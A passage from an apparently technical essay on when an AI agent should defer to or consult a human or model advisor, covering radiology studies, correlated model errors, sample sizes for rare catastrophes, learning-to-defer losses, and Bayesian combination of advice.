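A designer who measured the assistance only once and then kept it would have ended up with a feature that did nothing or did harm. When an agent sends its own opinion with a request, the designer needs to measure the advisor with that opinion attached, and to repeat the measurement as the advisor gains experience.

### Doctors and the cases an AI refers

Physicians, who unlike crowd workers are experts, show a similar pattern in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, which studies the diagnosis of a dangerous form of lung failure from chest X-rays. On the 20.8% of images where the AI was uncertain, physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the AI 59.6%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of this advantage is unclear. On the 5.6% of images where physicians were uncertain, the AI was right 79.4% of the time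 and physicians 62.6%.

The AI and the physicians were both uncertain on only 1.7% of the images, not far above the 1.2% expected by chance. That is encouraging for a system that asks for help, because the physicians were mostly unsure about different images than the AI was.

At the new sites in Leibig and colleagues' breast screening study, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and referred the rest to radiologists. With the main thresholds, this combination found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers and cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women than a single radiologist did. With another pair of thresholds, it found no more cancers than the radiologist but raised fewer false alarms.

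In the Dutch study, referral saved work without improving accuracy. The AI decided 38% of the examinations, and two radiologists read each of the others. Together they found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, against 6.7 when two radiologists read everything. The AI was worse at ranking cancers above normal images when it was uncertain, scoring 0.87 against 0.96 when it was certain, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But cancer was no more common among the uncertain examinations, at 8.6 per 1,000, than among the certain ones, at 9.8. An agent that asks when it is unsure may therefore send its advisor cases in which targets are as rare as before, unlike an agent that asks when it suspects danger.

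Both screening studies reused decisions that radiologists had made in ordinary practice, before any AI chose their cases. They assume that a radiologist would read a case the same way if an AI had referred it. The experiment in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The AI withheld some of its predictions and left those conditions to the clinicians. Withholding predictions partly protected the clinicians from the AI's mistakes, but they also missed more conditions than without any AI, and so undertreated patients.

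The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood a withheld prediction to express no opinion, but some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong. Clinicians with earlier experience of AI didn't show the effect, so training might prevent it. Even so, a designer can't assume that an advisor's accuracy on a set of cases will stay the same once the advisor learns that the agent was unsure about them.

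### Advisors that are models

When the advisor is a model, the designer can easily send it thousands of test requests. It is harder to find an advisor whose errors are independent of the agent's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* shows how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of combining forecasts. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Averaging three independent forecasters would cut the variance by 67%, but the errors of the paper's three models had a correlation of 0.77, which reduces the cut to 15%. The correlation was still 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training, so exposure to those answers doesn't explain it.

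Company names are a poor guide to which models err independently. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between the models.

A designer can look for more independent advisors by comparing how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. If two texts compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone, they share many patterns. The researchers corrected for character frequency so that the measure would reflect the order of the text. They then measured how much more often than chance each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong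 answers on ten separate benchmarks.

Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was a modest −0.22, and the correlation was clearly different from zero on only four individual benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared error averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. Choosing a dissimilar advisor might therefore halve the shared error above chance, but not eliminate it. Shared error was about 0.14 whether two models' answers had similar or different meanings, so similarity of meaning was no help as a guide.

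A model advisor may also guess when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate varies widely between leading models.

The rate matters to an agent that can stop or ask someone else, though it doesn't measure how much a model knows and may differ on other kinds of question. In the running example, the advisor doesn't answer 150 of the 500 requests correctly. If it guesses on 60% of those, the agent receives 90 wrong answers and 60 admissions of ignorance. If it guesses on 10%, the agent receives 15 wrong answers and 135 admissions of ignorance. A score that counts only right answers is 70% in both cases. Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, which makes sense when someone has to label every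 sentence. A designer whose agent has a safe default should count right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately.

The agent's own confidence can also be a poor guide to when to ask. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical models, cites work by Fanconi and van der Schaar in which passing medical questions up a chain of models based on confidence brought no savings for the accuracy achieved. It also cites evidence that models rarely decline to answer when declining matters most for patients.

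### How many requests to score

With *n* independent requests and a true accuracy of *p*, the standard error of the measured accuracy is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the 95% margin is about twice that. With 100 scored requests and a measured accuracy of 70%, the margin is 9 points either way, so the advisor in the running example could plausibly be from 61% to 79% accurate. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes about 900 requests.

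Deciding whether the advisor is more accurate than the agent takes more care. If the agent is right on 60% of requests and the advisor on 70%, and their errors are independent, 100 requests give a margin of error of about 13 points on the 10-point difference. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size requires about 350 requests. If the advisor errs only where the agent also errs, about 70 are enough, because every disagreement then favors the advisor. This is a practical reason to score both on the same requests, since the overlap in their errors wouldn't help if each were scored on a separate sample.

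Small groups need their own samples. In the well-chosen version of the running example, only 45 of the 500 requests are dangerous. If the advisor catches 84% of them, the margin of error on that figure is about 11 points, compared with 4 points for its overall accuracy.

Irreversible errors are the hardest to measure because a good advisor makes so few. Suppose the designer wants to show that advice leads to a catastrophe in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no catastrophes in *n* requests would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about *n* = 3,000. So the designer needs about 3,000 requests without a catastrophe to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. If one catastrophe occurs, the designer needs about 4,700 requests in total. At the running example's rate of 500 requests in 10,000 decisions, 3,000 requests take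 60,000 decisions.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the requests are independent and that the reference answers reveal every catastrophe. The thousands of dark traffic signals in San Francisco came from one power cut, and 3,000 requests from such an event would be little evidence about the next kind of emergency. If the people who supply the reference answers overlook one catastrophic answer in five, a clean record on 3,000 requests rules out only true rates above about 1 in 800. Reviewing recorded requests without acting on the answers at least lets the designer count potential catastrophes before they cause harm.

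### Advisors whose reliability drifts

All these calculations also assume that the advisor stays the same, but a provider may update a model advisor, and human advisors tire or improve. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In a simple image-labeling dataset, the paper also reports nine people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points from the first half of a session to the second, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

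A standard system for deciding when to ask learns one average model of the expert. Mou and colleagues let this model change over time. In one version, the system learns a separate asking rule for each position in a work session. Another version uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its inputs are the current image and whether the expert was right the last time the system asked and could check the answer.

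The researchers first tested these systems on small photographs, with a simulated expert whose accuracy rose and fell over 50 images in the same way as a real labeler's. For the three labelers they copied, a standard system was right on 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of images, and the recurrent version on 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. The gains were similar when they replayed the labelers' real answers, but they had only 200 answers from each person, so the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Systems that followed drift also did better on chest X-rays and on abusive posts. Those tests also used simulated experts, and for the X-rays the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to compare.

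Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of a session in advance. When the researchers withheld all feedback about the expert's answers, the recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points. A short run of outcomes is weak evidence of the expert's accuracy, since at 70% accuracy the margin of error after 20 requests is about 20 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but even when accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points, feedback added only about 0.6 points for the labeler it helped most.

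The simulated experts' accuracy depended only on the time, whereas a tired person may fail mainly on hard cases, which are the ones an agent sends. The system can measure an expert's accuracy only when it consults them, so if it stops consulting a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest consulting the expert occasionally to check. Where mistakes are irreversible, the agent can check with cases whose answers it already has, so that a wrong reply does no harm.

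## Choosing between the agent's answer and the advisor's

If a designer knows only that the agent is right on 60% of requests and the advisor on 70%, the best policy is to defer on all of them. A *deferral rule* can do better by choosing case by case. Because the rule also decides whether to ask the advisor, it usually has to choose before the advisor answers, so it relies on a prediction of how well the advisor would do.

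### From low confidence to a comparison

The oldest such rule is the *reject option*, which C. K. Chow studied in the 1950s. The machine answers when it is confident and otherwise hands the case over. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and handing over always carries a loss of *c*. A machine that is right with probability *b* has an expected loss of 1 − *b* if it answers, so it should hand over when *b* is below 1 − *c*.

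The single number *c* has to represent everything about the advisor. A designer who relied on the advisor's average accuracy, 94% in the running example, would set *c* at 0.06, and the agent would defer to the advisor whenever it was less than 94% sure. But in the cases where the agent asks for help, the advisor is right only 70% of the time, so *c* should be 0.30 and the threshold should be 70%.

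In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced *learning to defer*, which replaces the reject option's constant penalty with the advisor's loss on each case. They proved that the reject option is the special case in which the advisor does equally well on every case. In their example, a melanoma detector recognizes forms without pigment poorly, so it learns to pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

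*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the best possible rule for minimizing errors. For a given input, let *a* be the chance that the advisor is right and *b* the chance that the most likely answer is right. The agent should defer when *a* is at least *b*. If asking also carries a penalty *c*, *a* must exceed *b* by more than *c*. For a finished model that may not choose the most likely answer, *b* is the chance that its actual answer is right.

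In the earlier case, the advisor is right on 90% of one half of the 500 requests and 50% of the other, while the agent is right on 60% in both. Deferring on every request leaves 150 errors. Under the comparison rule, the agent defers only on the first half, which leaves 125. A confidence threshold cannot separate the two halves because the agent is equally unsure about both.

Confidence thresholds still work in many systems, and Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* A threshold is as good as the comparison rule if ranking cases by the agent's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the agent's advantage over the advisor. This holds if the advisor's error rate is constant. It also holds if the advisor's accuracy falls on the agent's hard cases, but more slowly than the agent's does. The crowd workers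 in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study roughly fit this description, which is why a simple threshold helped there.

A threshold on the agent's confidence fails when the advisor is a specialist. With ten possible answers, an advisor that is nearly perfect in its specialty but guesses elsewhere is right about 10% of the time outside it. An agent that is right half the time on those outside cases would do far better to answer them itself, but its confidence is low, so the threshold sends them to the advisor. The threshold also wastes requests on cases that nobody can settle, because the agent's confidence is low there too.

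### Learning the rule from examples

The agent can't look up *a* and *b*, so it has to learn the rule from past cases for which the designer has both the right answer and the advisor's answer. The goal is to minimize the number of errors the whole system makes, but gradient-based training can't do this directly because the number usually stays the same when the agent's parameters change slightly. Researchers therefore use a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute chosen so that minimizing it leads to the same decisions.

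Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. If there are *K* ordinary answers, the network gives a score *g* to each of *K* + 1 options. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

*q*(*k*) = exp(*g*(*k*)) / sum of exp(*g*(*j*)) over all *K* + 1 options *j*

For a training case with right answer *y* and advisor's answer *m*, the loss is

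*L* = −log *q*(*y*) − 1[*m* = *y*] × log *q*(defer)

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it is small when the right answer has a large share. The factor 1[*m* = *y*] equals 1 if the advisor was right and 0 otherwise, so the second term rewards a large share for deferring only on cases that the advisor got right. When the advisor was wrong, only the first term remains, and raising the share of the right answer tends to lower the share of deferring because the shares add up to 1.

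Suppose that in many yes-or-no cases that look identical to the agent, the right answer is "yes" 60% of the time and the advisor is right 70% of the time. The average loss is −0.6 log *q*(yes) − 0.4 log *q*(no) − 0.7 log *q*(defer). It is smallest when the shares are proportional to the three weights. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.7, gives about 35% for "yes", 24% for "no" and 41% for deferring. Deferring has the largest share, which is the right decision because the advisor is right more often than the agent would be if it always answered "yes".

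The loss uses only whether the advisor was right, not which wrong answer it gave. But it needs that information for every kind of case on which the rule will have to choose. Where the training data contain no advisor answers for a kind of case, the network extrapolates the shares from other cases.

Another limitation is that the mathematical guarantee, a kind of *consistency*, assumes a search over all possible functions, while real training searches a limited class (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025). Even if that class contains an agent and a rule that together make no errors, minimizing Mozannar and Sontag's loss may fail to find them. Mao and colleagues constructed losses that do find them under mild conditions. Neither guarantee covers inputs unlike those in the training data.

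### Training both together or adding a rule later

Mozannar and Sontag train the agent and the deferral rule together, which lets the agent specialize in the cases the advisor gets wrong. In their example, there are two groups of cases, the advisor handles the larger group perfectly, and the agent can only separate answers with a straight line. If the agent is trained alone, its line compromises between the groups and fits neither. Training it with the rule lets it leave the larger group to the advisor and fit the smaller one.

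Across 200 random artificial problems, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only with a loss that ignores the right answer whenever the advisor already knows it. With the ordinary loss, joint training had no advantage. On real data, the gains depended on how much data there was. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated advisor, the jointly trained system was right 70.1% of the time and the separately trained one 62.3%. On about 25,000 tweets that people had labeled for offensive language, the two systems were within half a percentage point of each other.

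Specialization is risky if the advisor can become unavailable. An agent that never learned the cases its advisor knows will do badly on them during an event like the San Francisco power cut, when answers come late or not at all. Madras and colleagues describe a safer variant in which the deferral decision doesn't affect how the predictor learns, so the predictor stays useful on its own.

For large pretrained models, joint training often takes too much compute. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) keep the model fixed and learn only the rule for when to defer, so a designer can change how often the agent asks by moving a threshold. In one especially simple version from Jitkrittum and colleagues, a second, smaller model learns to predict a number that is 1 if only the advisor was right, −1 if only the agent was right and 0 otherwise.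 The agent defers when the prediction exceeds the penalty for asking.

The designer should train this second model on cases the agent did not learn from. Mozannar and Sontag found that a model trained with an earlier type of loss, based on Madras and colleagues' approach, learned never to defer on a photograph task. The agent's loss on its training photographs fell toward zero while the advisor's stayed the same, so the agent always looked like the better choice.

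Training data usually includes fewer of the advisor's answers than right answers. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, the advisor had labeled only 5,000 photographs. They trained a model on these to predict where the advisor would err, and used its predictions for 50,000 more. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time. A separately trained comparison was right 95.1% of the time, no better than always asking the advisor, who was right about 95.2% of the time. The predictions helped here because all the photographs showed the same ten kinds of object. But the model would give equally definite predictions for a kind of case the advisor had never seen.

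### When some errors do far more harm

All these rules minimize the number of errors. In the running example, we assumed that the agent's errors and the advisor's were equally likely to be irreversible, but they may not be. Suppose an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and a catastrophe has a loss of 100, and the agent and the advisor perform as follows on the requests.

| | Right | Ordinary errors | Catastrophic errors | Expected cost per request |
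|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.39 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.39 |
| Advisor | 70% | 26% | 4% | 0.26 × 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.26 |

The advisor is more accurate than the agent, but deferring to it triples the expected loss. Over 500 requests, it would make 50 fewer errors but cause 20 catastrophes instead of 5. The agent is the better choice whenever a catastrophe is more than about 4.3 times as bad as an ordinary error. If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad, the advisor would be worth asking only if catastrophes were at most 1.1% of its answers.

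The low-prevalence effect could easily produce this mix of errors. If a false alarm is an ordinary error and a miss is a catastrophe, being stricter about raising alarms makes an advisor more accurate overall but also more dangerous, because the advisor misses more.

The cost-sensitive rule compares expected harm instead of accuracy. The agent should first choose the answer of its own with the lowest expected harm. If a shadow on a scan has a 5% chance of being a tumor, "clear" is the most likely answer, but its expected harm is 5, compared with 0.95 for recalling the patient. The agent should then defer if the advisor's answer would reduce expected harm by at least the penalty for asking.

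Mozannar and Sontag give a surrogate for this problem too. For each training case, it weights the log of each option's share by how far that option's loss is below the largest loss. Suppose one wrong answer would be catastrophic, another would be harmless, and the advisor gave the catastrophic one. The right answer gets a weight of 100, the harmless error 99, and both the catastrophic answer and deferral 0. Training therefore discourages catastrophes strongly but only weakly favors the right answer over the harmless error.

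The rule depends on how often the advisor's errors are catastrophic, and estimating this takes more data than estimating the advisor's accuracy. If errors are independent, a designer would need about 420 scored requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 4% in the table. A training set may contain only a handful of the advisor's catastrophic errors, and a few unusual ones can then determine where the agent defers.

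Fraud detection has the same imbalance. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) uses a million synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% are fraudulent. A system that approved every application would be 98.9% accurate and catch no fraud, so the method gives each application its own penalty for error.

Optimizing accuracy can also increase harms that the designer didn't count. In Mozannar and Sontag's tweet experiment, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. A simulated advisor treated the two groups about equally, with a gap of 0.03. When the system chose between the classifier and the advisor by confidence, it was more biased than either alone, with a gap of 0.449.

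### What goes wrong in rare regions

The comparison rule needs estimates of the agent's and the advisor's chances of being right, and both estimates are least accurate for rare inputs. If the advisor in the running example labels 2,000 randomly chosen cases, about 100 will be cases the agent would send it, and only about nine of those will be dangerous. Nine answers are too few to tell whether the advisor catches 60% or 90% of the dangerous cases, let alone which kinds it catches.

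With so few examples, the deferral rule extrapolates. It may have learned that the advisor is good at blurry images because the blurry images in the training data were easy ones. It will then defer on a new kind of blurry image with no indication that it is extrapolating. The agent's confidence can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. If the agent is right on 60% of them but estimates its accuracy at 85%, it will answer them itself even when the advisor is right on 70%.

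Jitkrittum and colleagues show that choosing the wrong party increases the expected loss by exactly the gap between the two options' expected losses. The choice therefore hardly matters where agent and advisor are about equally good. In the example with catastrophes, each request wrongly sent to the advisor adds 2.87 to the loss on average, compared with 0.10 for a wrong choice when only accuracy matters.

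A designer could have the agent defer whenever it is uncertain, without learning anything about the advisor. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared this approach with learned deferral on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that can cause blindness. They tested two learned methods and five measures of uncertainty, all built on the same type of network.

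The simplest measure, softmax, is how close the network's output is to 50%. The others run ten variants of a network and measure how much their outputs differ. SWAG draws the variants from a distribution fitted to the network's weights during training, while a Bayesian neural network learns such a distribution directly. Monte Carlo dropout creates the variants by randomly switching off parts of one network.

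The table shows results for six of the seven methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes. The last two columns show how each method's balanced accuracy on the images it did not defer changed as it deferred more images. This accuracy should rise if a method defers the right images.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, nothing deferred | Glaucoma images recognized | Ordinary test images | Images with added noise |
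|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, one stage | 74.6% | 64.3% | rose, then fell | erratic |
| Learned, two stages | 71.1% | 44.2% | rose, then fell | fell throughout |
| Softmax | 73.5% | 53.2% | rose | unreliable |
| SWAG | 76.6% | 70.5% | rose | rose |
| Bayesian network | 67.4% | 39.0% | rose | rose |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.6% | 64.6% | fell | unreliable |

On ordinary images, one learned method began to defer the wrong cases when it deferred about 15% of images, and the other when it deferred about 40%. The two-stage method had learned the shortcut of deferring images with glaucoma whether or not it could classify them. On noisy images, it consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly and kept ones it got wrong. Small changes in the penalty for deferring also drastically changed how often the learned methods deferred.

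Uncertainty thresholds did better overall, but the results depended greatly on the choice of uncertainty measure. Most uncertainty values were close to zero, so a small change in the threshold sometimes made a method defer everything. The Bayesian network's values were so small that Wundram and Baumgartner consider it impractical to tune. When they tried photographs from a camera not in the training data, no model classified well enough for a meaningful test of deferral.

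The study is good evidence that learned rules can fail to recognize the agent's own errors, though it covers only one dataset and two learned methods. It is not evidence about advisors, because both learned methods gave deferral a fixed penalty, which left them with no information about where a doctor would err, and the scores ignored what happened to the deferred images. An uncertainty threshold needs no data about the advisor in a rare region only because it assumes the advisor is good enough there.

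### Several advisors with different strengths

With several advisors, the agent should compare its own chance of being right with each advisor's and use the answer most likely to be right. Each advisor's chance of being right in the rare region is another unknown. The most useful advisor there may also be a specialist that is seldom the best choice elsewhere, and ordinary training tends to overlook such advisors.

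Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, traced the problem to the requirement that the shares add up to 1. The simplest extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds a term for each advisor that was right. If six of eight advisors get a case right, it counts seven times as much in training as it would for an ordinary classifier. Cases that most advisors get right tend to be easy, so training gives the most weight to cases where the choice of advisor matters least.

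Another method rewards only the highest-scoring advisor among those that were correct. This prevents the overcounting but lowers the scores of the other correct advisors, so an advisor with a small early lead keeps winning. In an artificial test with a rare specialist, this method never chose the specialist on cases that other advisors also got right.

Montreuil and colleagues instead separately estimate each advisor's chance of being right, so one advisor's success doesn't lower another's score. Their method chose the specialist 99.4% of the time in the same test. In a test on small photographs, with 8 to 32 simulated advisors that largely duplicated one another, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with 91% for the classifier alone. The accuracy of one shared-score method fell from 86% with 8 advisors to 78% with 32. Montreuil and colleagues' method still needs every advisor's answers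 on labeled cases and assumes that every advisor stays available.

Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, address the same neglect of specialists when all the advisors are already trained models. Their training gives each advisor its own margin, by which its score should beat the others' on cases that suit it. They object to repeating the specialist's cases in the training data instead, because the rule would then be trained for a different mix of cases from the one it will meet. On a test of general knowledge, their method sent more questions to small, cheap models where these were good enough, while the older method overused expensive generalists. This shows the method can correct a bias toward the usual choice, but the neglected models in the test were cheap ones rather than experts in rare dangers.

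Advisor answers are expensive, and the method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) needs far fewer of them than learned methods do. It uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's output into a set of plausible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise it asks the advisor who has been best at telling those labels apart. The method used 840 labels per advisor for skin lesions, compared with 8,000 for the learned methods, and 1,500 for photographs of objects, compared with 50,000. It was more accurate than all the learned methods with two of the three lesion models and roughly matched them on the photographs.

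This method is risky for rare cases. It never checks whether the chosen advisor is better than the model, so an ambiguous case always goes to an advisor. It also scores advisors only on past cases where both the right label and the advisor's answer were in the plausible set. If a doctor often mistakes a plausible disease for one outside the set, those errors don't count. The scores are also coarse, because each advisor in the skin test had only 140 scored answers across seven kinds of lesion, or 20 per kind if spread evenly. The probability that the set contains the right label is an average over cases like those used to calibrate it, so it isn't guaranteed for unfamiliar ones.

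*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a setting where the available advisors and their reliability may change from one decision to the next, and the system learns only from the options it chooses. An advisor that does badly on common cases may then get few requests of any kind, which leaves little evidence about whether it does well on rare ones.

### Advisors with limited capacity

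Each request also takes time that the advisor could spend on another one. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models this with a queue. For each question, a language model produces an answer and a confidence level. The system either accepts the answer or puts the question in line for a human expert. It incurs a penalty for each wrong answer, each review, and each question that waits.

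The best rule compares the expected penalty for the model's error with the full penalty for asking, which includes the extra waiting that one more question causes. The agent defers when the model's accuracy at its current confidence level is below a threshold, which falls as the queue grows. The paper's main experiments set the penalty at 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and gave the expert a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round. By the paper's formula, the threshold is then at most 1 − (0.25 + 0.65 × 0.03/0.35), or about 69%, so even with an empty queue, an answer more likely than that to be right isn't worth checking.

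The system has to estimate the model's accuracy at each confidence level, and it can check an answer only by asking. If the model happens to be right on the first few checked answers at some level, a naive learner stops checking that level and never corrects its overestimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm instead uses a low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises only as evidence accumulates, so it asks more at first and less later. They proved that its extra loss, compared with a system given the accuracies from the start, grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of questions. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

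Confidence was measured as the agreement among 20 answers to the same question. Agreement was a useful guide to correctness on math problems but nearly useless on medical exam questions, where the two models tested were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. On the medical questions, a system that treated agreement as the chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of the best learning version. Using low estimates of accuracy protects against this problem for a confidence level as a whole, but it can miss a rare kind of question on which the model is confidently wrong if the same level contains thousands of easy ones.

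The method needs no data about the advisor in the rare region because it assumes that the experts are always right. In the running example, the agent's answers are wrong on 40% of requests, so a perfect advisor would save 0.40 per request, which can justify the cost of about 0.31 when the queue is empty. The actual advisor saves only 0.10, less than the price of the review. The advisor's mistakes would also make the agent look less accurate than it is, leading it to ask even more often. On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, an agent that is right 60% of the time would agree with this advisor only 54% of the time.

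Saketos and colleagues also assume that questions arrive independently of one another and of how fast the experts work. Neither assumption held during the San Francisco power cut. Under a rule that accounted for the queue, the cars would have sent fewer requests as the backlog grew, but they would then have had to handle the remaining dark signals without help.

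## Using an answer that may be wrong

An agent can treat the advisor's answer as evidence, weigh it against what it already believes and act on the result. A deferral rule, by contrast, uses one party's answer and discards the other. Treating the answer as evidence is most useful when the advisor is weak, because an answer too unreliable to follow can still contain information.

### Updating by Bayes' rule

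Suppose the agent gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and the advisor says B. Bayes' rule determines how far the agent should move:

odds of B afterwards = odds of B before × (chance of hearing "B" if B is right) / (chance of hearing "B" if A is right)

If the advisor is right 70% of the time on such cases, whichever option is correct, the fraction is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The odds of B rise from 0.67 to 1.56, a probability of 61%. The result depends heavily on the accuracy the designer assumes.

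| Assumed accuracy of the advisor | Probability of B after the advisor says B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | A |
| 70% | 61% | B |
| 94% | 91% | B |

In the running example, a designer who used the advisor's average accuracy would be in the last row. The agent would still correctly choose B, but it would be far too confident. If it were told to stop unless it was 90% sure, it would go ahead.

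With two options and an advisor who is equally accurate on both, the agent should switch to the advisor's answer exactly when the advisor's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. This is the deferral rule, so in the running example Bayes' rule gives the same 70% accuracy as deferring on every request. With Bayes' rule, however, the agent also learns which answers to trust. If the two parties' errors are independent, they agree on 270 of the 500 requests, and their shared answer is right 78% of the time. On the other 230, the advisor is right only 61% of the time, so an agent with a safe default might choose that default instead.

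Most advisors aren't equally accurate on both options. Suppose the advisor recognizes 84% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. Hearing "dangerous" then multiplies the odds of danger by about 17, and hearing "safe" multiplies them by about 0.17. If the agent starts at 9%, the share of dangerous cases among well-chosen requests, its estimate rises to 62% after "dangerous" or falls to 1.6% after "safe". If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the agent should stop whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%, so it should stop after either answer and gains nothing by asking. With these numbers, the answer can change the decision only if the agent's initial estimate is between about 0.06% and 5.6%.

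An agent using Bayes' rule can also learn from an advisor who is usually wrong. With two options, an advisor who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because the agent can move toward the option the advisor rejected. Only an advisor who is right 50% of the time is useless. But a designer would want strong evidence before inverting anyone's advice, since a small error in estimating the advisor's accuracy could mean it is actually above 50%.

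*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) applies the rule to images with many possible labels. It summarizes the person's answers in a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true label. For every label, the method multiplies the classifier's probability by the table's entry for the person's answer and that label, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In one case, a person labeled a picture of a bear as a dog, while the classifier gave "bear" a probability of 78%. The combined method chose "bear" with a probability of 74%.

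On small photographs in ten categories, the person was wrong 4.6% of the time, the classifier 6.1% and the combination 2.9%. On distorted photographs in 16 categories, the figures were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. This gain requires the classifier's probabilities, because a weighted vote between two parties can never be more accurate than the better one. The combination would follow an overconfident classifier too often, so Kerrigan and colleagues first rescale the classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right.

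The method beat both the person and the classifier with as few as ten labeled examples, which could be useful for rare cases. But ten examples are too few to estimate a table with 100 entries, so they barely change the method's starting assumption that the person is about as accurate as the classifier was on its training data. This worked because the crowd workers were about as good as the classifier. With an advisor who is much weaker on the requested cases, starting from the same assumption would repeat the mistake of the designer who assumed 94%.

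### When the two share information or errors

Multiplying the evidence in this way assumes that, given the right answer, the advisor's errors are independent of the agent's. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of A after studying a scan, and an advisor who is right 70% of the time looks at the same scan and says A. The rule raises the agent's confidence in A to 90%. But if the agent had already used all the information in the scan, its confidence should stay at 80%, because the advisor has only repeated evidence the agent had counted.

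Nalisnick and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the model already makes the best possible use of the information it shares with the human, combining it with the human's answer by this method distorts its probabilities whenever that answer is even slightly informative. Their experiments fit the theory. On the distorted photographs, where people and classifier see the same image, the classifier with the most realistic probabilities never produced the best combination. On images of skin lesions, it did when the simulated human saw only the patient's age, the patient's sex and the lesion's location, which the classifier couldn't see.

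When the agent and advisor share errors, the advice can also be less reliable when they agree than when they disagree. Suppose that in the running example the advisor errs only on requests that the agent also gets wrong. With two options, they then agree on 450 requests and are right on 300 of them, or 67%. On the 50 where they disagree, the advisor is always right. An agent that assumed independent errors would expect agreed answers to be right 78% of the time and would use its safe default when they disagree, ignoring the only advice that is certain to be right.

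A designer can count how often B was right in past requests where the agent favored A at about 60% and the advisor said B. This frequency already reflects any errors the agent and advisor share, so the designer doesn't have to assume their errors are independent. However, each combination of confidence and advice requires its own cases, and dangerous requests are scarce.

Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the confusion matrix averages over all cases with the same true label, a further problem that counting doesn't solve. A radiologist who catches 95% of obvious tumors and 50% of faint ones gets a single entry for tumors. If the agent asks mostly about faint ones, a table built from ordinary cases will make every "clear" answer seem more reliable than it is. The table should therefore be built from the cases the agent asks about, although it will still average over differences among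 them.

### Asking for information instead of a verdict

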